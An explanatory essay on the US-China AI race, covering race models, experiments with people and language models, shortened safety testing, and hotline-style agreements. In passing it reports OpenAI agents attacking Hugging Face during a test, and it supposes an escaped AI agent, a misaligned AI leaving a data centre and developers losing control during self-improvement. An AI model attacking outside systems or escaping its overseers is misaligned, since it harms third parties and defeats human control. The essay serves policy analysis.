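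Narayanan and Kapoor think countries have little reason to race to adopt AI carelessly, because most of the accidents would happen at home. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose dangers fell mostly on the countries that built them and caused a backlash there. They leave military AI out of this argument and treat deliberate misuse separately. They also admit that American rhetoric about a race is far more about developing models than adopting them, so the comparison does not address fears of a race to develop the most capable model.

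Narayanan and Kapoor believe both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. The attack on Hugging Face in July is hard to reconcile with this view, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during one of the company's own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to trust an AI system with important tasks only after it had done well on minor ones, and to redesign it if it misbehaved. That is a sensible account of how a hospital buys software, but these checks offer less protection against a system that can cause harm before anyone has bought it.

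They recommend resilience, meaning preparing society to withstand harm from AI, whoever built it and whatever it was meant to do. For example, email filters and browser warnings can stop a fraudulent message even if no developer stopped a model from writing it. A later reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, defends this approach to readers who accept that AI will change the economy slowly but are not reassured about safety. It says that the safety argument depends on spreading defences across society, not on slow adoption, and that keeping powerful models in a few hands fails as soon as that single barrier does.

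Resilience still depends partly on who builds first. Firefox's makers benefited from early access to Mythos Preview, so a lead of a few months can help defenders if the leader shares its model with them, even if the lead gives no country lasting power.

### Does coming first bring a lasting advantage?

On present evidence, the first company to build a better model gains only a short advantage. The top position changes hands often, customers switch easily, and rivals soon match a new method. But most of the companies that take turns at the top are American, so the United States could still hold a steady lead over China.

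The case for a lasting national advantage rests mostly on recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would keep widening a lead, because returns in technology normally diminish. Developers have to multiply their compute for each further step in performance, and even an AI that excelled at research would have to wait for chips, factories and electricity. China is strong in electricity. Arbel and Tokson expect followers to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves.

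That last step doesn't follow, because a lag can matter more without getting longer. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". At ten times the normal speed, a lag of six and a half months would equal nearly five and a half years of progress at the old pace. China would still be six and a half months behind, but its armed forces might be using equipment from an earlier generation. If progress then slowed, the lag would matter less and less, and the leader would keep its advantage only if it had done something irreversible in the meantime.

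Copying would not necessarily remove the advantage either. Suppose Chinese spies stole the best American model on the day it was finished. By 80,000 Hours' estimate, China would have about a sixteenth of the computing power, so it could run roughly a sixteenth as many copies. If the copies in each country were doing its AI research, the United States could soon pull ahead again. A lasting advantage is therefore more plausible for the country with the most chips than for whoever makes a discovery first.

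Self-improvement has shown little sign yet of producing runaway leads. METR found that AI has helped Anthropic speed up, yet the company's best public model only ties with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index. Both companies have a great deal of compute and use AI in their research, so the tie suggests that well-equipped rivals have been able to keep up with each other so far. It is weaker evidence about a rival with far fewer chips, or about systems that can do research without human help.

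Even a large lead in AI might not bring military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think military strength will continue to depend largely on having many important weapons, such as drones, which take time to manufacture. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers, but Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects that countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence.

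Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a sudden explosion of self-improvement is the event most likely to produce a decisive lead, but that the leader could easily lose control of its own systems during it. A country gains no lasting advantage from AI that it cannot direct. They claim to have shown only that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose, not that it is impossible. That seems right for the next few years, but neither side has much evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research.

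### If the competitors believe in it

The best reply to all these critics is that competitors can be racing even if the prize they expect doesn't exist. In 1909 Britain feared that Germany was secretly building warships. The fear was partly mistaken, but it led Britain to order extra dreadnoughts, and Germany had to respond to them. In July 2025 President Trump said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and argues that only money and physical limits restrain them.

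Grace could accept all of this, because her question is whether the racers are acting in their own interest. If they are mistaken about their interest, someone might be able to persuade them to stop, which would be much harder if they were right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that no country is certain to race regardless of what its rival does, and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to do the same. They don't say what a country should do if it knew that its rival would never stop.

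The critics' reasons lead to different answers in that case. If Arbel and Tokson are right that a lead is worth little, a country loses little by being careful while its rival hurries. If Grace's fear is right, one country's caution may not be enough. Her image of the horse is misleading here, because soldiers hidden in a wooden horse mainly threaten the city that lets them in, while a misaligned AI that escaped from a Chinese data centre could harm Americans too. Someone who shares her fear therefore needs to influence the other racers as well as hold back.

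### What the critics would do instead

Arbel and Tokson want governments to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as they do for medicines, cars and toxic chemicals, without treating deregulation as a necessity. They would still support American chip design, data centres and power generation, and would aim to make AI safer and more reliable as well as more capable. They think that once governments stop treating AI development as a race with a finish line, they can also consider pacing, shared safety standards and agreements on military AI. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China into a race it has not clearly joined.

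Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is more room for cooperation than most Americans realise. In February 2025 Chinese specialists, with government support, founded a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes and proposed international work on serious AI risks. The existing network of institutes had no Chinese members, and Washington had restricted exports to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke would like the United States to take up the offer, although they accept that rivalry will continue.

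Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on his work with Kapoor, sum up the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen existing defences, give defenders access to powerful AI and require companies to be more open. CFG's *AI Preparedness* applies a similar idea to Europe without assuming that AI will be a normal technology. CFG's researchers started with more than 40 policies and kept 20 that they expected to work in five futures, including an arms race, a plateau in progress and a takeoff driven by self-improving AI. Better cyber defence and more research on AI safety are among the most urgent, since Europe would need them in all five.

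These critics do not share a programme, and they disagree sharply about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available because they fear the concentration of power more than they fear superintelligence. They admit that if they are wrong about superintelligence, the same policy could help release a system that nobody can control. To someone who shares Grace's worry, making powerful models available to everyone would spread a hidden danger.

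## Does competition force developers to give up safety?

Developers who believe an AI race has a prize have a reason to hurry, whether or not the prize is real. How much safety they give up should depend on how close their rivals are, how much they mind losing, how dangerous they think the technology is and whether they can see what the others are doing. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of these choices, and researchers have tested one such race with people and with language models. The formal models can't predict what a particular company will do, but they show which beliefs would make racing rational.

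### The follower who never wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

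A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, so winning this way is worth s − d to it. If the follower holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s, and that is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. It will therefore undercut the leader if

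s − d > s(1 − e), or, after rearranging, s > d/e.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without provoking the follower is s = d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without showing these steps.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead and e = 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. If e were 0.2 or less, the leader could be completely safe. The follower loses in all these cases, and the leader cuts its precautions only because the follower could otherwise overtake it.

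This partly supports people who want the United States to have a long lead over China, since doubling the lead, d, makes the leader twice as safe, up to the maximum. But halving the enmity, e, has the same effect, so a government that doubles its lead by measures that also double the enmity between the two countries does not make the leader any safer.

### When it helps not to know

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for teams whose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. On this scale, a team could gain at most 1 by dropping every precaution, so the gap in ability between two teams can be up to twice that gain.

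| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If teams know nothing about anyone's ability, cutting precautions a little only slightly improves a team's chance of winning and makes its AI more dangerous if it wins, so with two teams it isn't worth doing. A leader that can see a rival just behind it knows that a small difference in safety will decide the race. If teams know only their own abilities, the weaker ones take the largest risks, but the strongest team still wins. Competition is therefore more dangerous when teams can see each other's abilities than when they know only their own, though this can reverse if enmity is low and ability matters little.

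In 2013, nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build, so it was fair to describe the field as ignorant. That description no longer fits, because developers publish their test scores and can see that they are close together. The model also lets each team choose its level of safety only once, so no team can respond if a rival chooses a lower level.

### A race in which firms can respond

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh removed that limitation in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), published shortly after Amodei's September essay. In their model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

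There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, both face the same hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has occurred yet. The hazard can grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not make the firms safe immediately, because their existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

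A firm at full speed increases its own profit at a rate α and reduces its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both keep pace with the threshold, it grows at only g(α − β), but they face no danger. For a constant hazard λ, both therefore earn more by racing if λ is less than the growth they would give up by slowing down together, (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival does not slow down in return. These two amounts divide the possible outcomes into three regions.

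| Hazard | Behaviour that can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two values | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

Behaviour "can last" here if neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone, which economists call an equilibrium. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are hazards of 0.5 and 1, equivalent to a 39 and a 63 per cent chance of disaster in one unit of time. The firms tolerate these risks because racing for one unit of time would multiply a firm's profit by more than seven if its rival stood still. If α and β were a tenth as large, the boundaries would correspond to chances of about 5 and 10 per cent.

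In the first region, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Even a well-verified promise to slow down would not help, because neither firm wants the other to keep it. Everyone else loses, and the firms in this model ignore those losses. A government would have to make the firms bear more of the losses or limit their speed.

The middle region is a stag hunt, so mistrust alone can keep both firms racing. In the third region, a leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, so racing cannot be permanent.

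Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster or firms are more patient. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can. In this model, two equally advanced firms that are already far above the threshold will also keep racing, because they would lose too much growth by waiting for safety to catch up.

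### Progress behind closed doors

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not see that a company has sped up until months later. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead before its rival can react. The lag can determine whether pacing survives when the hazard is between the lowest and highest regions. In the lowest region pacing fails even without a lag, and in the highest it can survive a lag of any length.

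Their formula gives the longest lag that pacing can survive. With the same figures for growth and safety, their discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.7, it falls to 0.20. If one unit were a year, these limits would be about seven months and ten weeks. The less dangerous the firms think the technology is, the sooner they need to know that a rival has sped up.

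This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safer. But the teams in their model cannot respond to what they learn, so a team learns only how hard it has to race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival for breaking an agreement, but only if they can see the breach. Embedded evaluators might offer some of both advantages by reporting that a company had broken an agreed limit without publishing exactly how capable its unreleased models were.

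### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), quantifies the harm from competition. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all.

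If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same research share for all of them, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the chance would fall only to 47 per cent.

The model's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces that share. The model can therefore show what could make companies race this fast and how they might respond if the incentives changed, but not that they do race this fast. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on compute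 doubling every six months throughout. The common rule cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent of compute, and the companies still finish because their total compute grows nearly 3,000-fold.

Racing companies go faster than is best for them as a group, for two reasons. Each wants to win the prize from the others, although some company will win it however fast they go. Each also counts only a third of the hazard its research adds, because the other two bear the rest. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

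Under the common rule, one more month of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by at least 0.0025, to make up for the wait. A racing company would require a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 is for the wait, 0.005 comes from the hazard externality and 0.075 comes from the contest.

The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other, so it is harder to say how much of the danger each causes. Removing the contest first would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement from a common rule. But if Gan removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the improvement. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe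 at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, that average drops to 44 per cent, so the conclusion that the contest is the main cause depends on a very pessimistic assumption.

The model stops working if that chance is below about 12 per cent, because no level of competition then leads companies to settle on spending half their compute on research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys did not ask specifically about a rapid takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous, but someone who accepts such low figures has little reason to rely on an even split.

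More competitors make the race worse in most of Gan's cases. With two companies, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent, and with four or five it is 81 per cent. Companies respond to extra safety work by racing faster, which offsets part of its benefit. If each of three companies used 25 per cent of its compute for safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

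### One company's restraint, and open publication

If only one of Gan's three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This drop of 18 percentage points is only 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve, but it is a lot for one company to contribute.

A company that stopped alone would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from a third to about 1 per cent. Gan's payoff formula implies that its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even after counting its better chance of survival, while each rival's would roughly double. This gives some support to both sides of the argument about whether a company should stop alone, because stopping would make everyone safer but most of the benefit would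 go to the companies that kept going.

Gan's most surprising result is that open publication would end the contest between companies. If every company published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also move the whole industry forward, so a company would weigh the full hazard of that research against the time it saved. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to. Plan A's requirement to publish algorithms rests partly on similar reasoning.

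In practice, publication would fall well short of this. A delay of a few months would give the publisher a head start, and companies would want to keep some research private. Gan does not mention that published findings would also reach foreign rivals. If Chinese developers already keep up partly by following American work, open publication could slow the race among American companies but make the race between the two countries closer.

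### Which game are states playing?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone therefore always loses security, and both states cut safety to the minimum.

But the formula has no term for disaster, and most of its conclusion follows from that omission. If the multiple is less than 1, each state even gains security when both race. A pause can look attractive only if the states count the danger from AI as part of their own security.

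A small variation on Armstrong and colleagues' scoring shows how much this matters. Suppose two equal states each choose either to race or to take care. A careful state never causes a disaster, but a state that races against a careful rival always finishes first. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. With e at 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth half as much as one's own. The risks below are invented for illustration.

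| Risk of disaster if one races / both race | Payoff against a careful rival: race / take care | Payoff against a racing rival: race / take care | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% / 40% | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.35 | Stag hunt |
| 30% / 60% | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.30 / 0.35 | Care is always best |

In the last row, a state should hold back out of self-interest alone, whatever its rival does, because joining the race would double the risk of disaster. But if e were 1, the same risks would create a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival were careful, a state would score 0.70 by racing and 0.50 by holding back. If its rival raced, it would score 0.20 by racing and 0 by holding back. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about AI safety and still face different incentives, because one feared defeat more.

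Public statements suggest that American officials see a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins implies an e close to 1, and Trump plays down the risk. American companies are harder to classify, because their leaders' calls for pacing suggest a stag hunt but their release schedules do not. A government would hold back for selfish reasons only if it believed that its own project added a great deal of danger even with a rival already racing. Few officials in Washington or Beijing have said anything like that.

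### People in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.

Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who were level shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk that losers did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied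 by a fixed maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn about 61 on average if the maximum chance of a setback was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent. Always choosing Unsafe was therefore a bad strategy in the two riskier groups. But a player could beat someone who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe in a single round. Even at the 90 per cent maximum, that would earn about 99 points on average, because one Unsafe round in nine adds only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

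Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People were no more careful at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and their general taste for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group, in which people appear to have chosen Unsafe somewhat more often. One caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but it conflicts with the paper's regressions and discussion.

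The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy each other. In the main regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just done so, which fits the stag hunt. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but this result only just reached significance in one version of the regression and missed it in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the effect seemed to disappear or even reverse. The experiment is decent evidence that people match a rival's recklessness, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. The players also risked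 only their own winnings, whereas an AI company may endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

An older and looser kind of evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which participants act as governments and AI companies over several imagined years. In 2025 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues drew lessons from 43 games held over four years. They reported that races tended to destabilise the imagined world and that good outcomes usually needed cooperation between players. These are the impressions of people who ran the games. There was no comparison group, and the organisers had designed the world in which the players competed.

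### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which language models played the same game. Seven models each played 30 two-player races, with the same three levels of risk. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time.

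OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but no single factor explained much of its play, whereas people's choices depended mainly on what the opponent had just done. People also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of most models did.

Probably not every model understood the game, and a model can give sensible-looking answers without being able to follow the race. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in a small model that was not among the seven, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent.

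Small changes to the instructions also altered how the models played. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent). When the researchers described its company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and warn against treating them as a measure of a model's general safety. The findings are a good reason to distrust simulations that use language models to predict what companies or governments would do.

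### How long companies test their models

The most direct sign that competition reduces safety would be less testing before release. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had begun to give some testers only days. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

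METR, an outside tester, wrote in its report on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released the same month, that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time and that more effort would probably have brought out higher performance. This is first-hand evidence that the test was hurried, but it doesn't show why. Competition is one possible reason, but a company might also shorten testing because its tools have improved or a new model differs little from the last one.

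OpenAI came closer to describing the effect of competition in the same month, when it revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. As in a stag hunt, OpenAI's caution under this policy can depend on whether its competitors are cautious too.

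Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run shows that a company near the front can still choose to wait. A harder test would be whether a company would delay a finished model for safety reasons when a rival was about to overtake it. Embedded evaluators could make such cases easier to judge by recording when each round of testing began, what remained unfinished at release and who decided to go ahead.

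## Can rival states restrain each other without a treaty?

An embedded evaluator might tell one American company whether another was keeping its word, but no one does this between the United States and China. The two governments have no treaty that limits AI, though they have held talks, agreed to set up an emergency channel and made general statements about human control. Some strategists expect threats to achieve more than talks, and think each country could deter the other from rushing to build superintelligence by being ready to sabotage the attempt.

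### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on military strategy, says that China's statement about AI two years later echoed that sentence. Neither president gave up much, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch missiles. Neither country can inspect the other's command system. The promise also covers only the final decision, so AI may still produce the warning of an attack and the list of responses that a president chooses from.

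Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 led to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The two governments gave the dialogue different names. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and does not mention the new term. The list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

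The more important difference was over the purpose of the talks. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi instead spoke of keeping AI under human control, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise to work together to prevent its misuse. China's foreign ministry then called the dialogue a step towards global rules in which the United Nations would have a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. Trump has since said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Beijing may therefore want the dialogue to lead to global rules, and Washington may want it to take their place.

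Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks, and China's commerce ministry says they held a first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This exchange is the part of the dialogue most likely to improve technical control. A government can usually share a test without handing over the model it was designed for, although a test for dangerous biological knowledge may itself reveal some of that knowledge.

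Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US government's international broadcaster, VOA, reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump in general terms that the two countries should ensure "AI remains under human control".

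The understanding has no written text, so it is only as clear as Bessent's description of it, and he described it in two ways. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Suppose a general orders an offensive and releases a thousand drones that choose their own targets. This satisfies the second version because a person launched the operation, but it violates the first because nobody takes part in the drones' decisions. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do to count as involved.

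Trump added on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He didn't say what they would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a sharp change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met together for the first time during the trip, and agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

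### What hotlines and naval rules achieved

The dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union began using such measures after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between the two leaders took hours to send, translate and deliver. In 1963 they set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. They chose teleprinters because written messages left less room for mistakes than telephone calls.

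The hotline between Washington and Moscow helped prevent a misunderstanding during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for an American attack on Egypt, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going and why. Washington used it again during the 1973 war. Washington and Moscow added permanent centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks in 1987, and extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 President Obama sent Putin a warning about Russian interference in the American election. Rival states can use a hotline to explain their actions or send warnings, but it can't make the recipient comply.

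The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely and sometimes colliding, while aircraft flew low over the other navy's decks. The agreement barred crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other navy's ships in mock attacks, required a ship watching another to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and established signals for ships to announce their movements. Officers from the two navies met each year to review the incidents one by one, mostly out of public view.

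Serious incidents became less common, and the meetings continued through the hostility of the early 1980s. Relations were already improving when the agreement began, so it may not be the only cause. The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest against their presence. It also did not slow the naval race, since the Soviet navy kept building larger and more capable ships throughout the 1970s.

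Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. European states, Russia and the United States exchange information about their armed forces under the Vienna Document, but in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop. China has a record of not answering calls in a crisis. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have sometimes treated military contacts as a reward for good behaviour, but an emergency channel is most useful when relations are at their worst.

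### What is different about an AI incident

An AI incident may be much less clear than a collision between two ships, where both captains know what has happened and which navies are involved. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American computers and had no easy way to tell whether it was accidental or ordered. An explanation from American officials would have helped, but only if they already knew what had happened.

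Governments are less likely to learn quickly of an AI incident than of a collision at sea, because private companies run most AI systems. A navy hears about a collision from its own crew, while a government may have to wait for a company to discover what its AI agents have done and then admit it. An American or Chinese law requiring companies to report such incidents within hours would probably do more to improve the communication channel between the two governments than better equipment would. Without such a law, an attack that spreads within minutes could be over before the government responsible knew it had begun.

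Reporting an AI incident may also give away secrets, whereas a captain who apologises for a near miss reveals nothing about his ship that the other captain can't see. A government that reports an escaped AI agent may have to say what the agent could do, how it got out and which defences failed, all of which its rival could use. Each government therefore has a reason to report late and say little.

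The two governments have not said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough to raise through the channel or what each country would tell the other. The 1972 naval agreement avoided much of this trouble by naming specific acts that officers could recognise. An AI equivalent might start with break-ins to foreign networks by AI agents acting without orders, and the theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Naval officers who knew the work also ran the 1972 agreement, whereas a treasury secretary and a vice-premier who handles trade lead the AI dialogue. Their involvement gives the dialogue access to both presidents, but also means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it.

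The shared interest is at least as strong as it was at sea. Bessent has suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Neither country gains from those dangers, so officials can exchange warnings about them without deciding who is ahead. War on the Rocks similarly argues for keeping the aims narrow, and warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

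### Military AI and the pressure to decide faster

In the narrow sense, an AI arms race is a contest in weapons and military decision-making. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets, steer drones and plan operations. Much of the advantage is speed. If one army can find a target and fire in two minutes while its enemy needs ten, the enemy has a strong reason to speed up, and the easiest way is to remove human checks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their opponents. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

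The risk is greatest with nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to assess the warning, but he judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm.

A person who is formally involved may not have that time. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the plane as an incoming missile. The battery's crew chose to fire, but they had about a minute to decide and little information beyond what the computer showed them.

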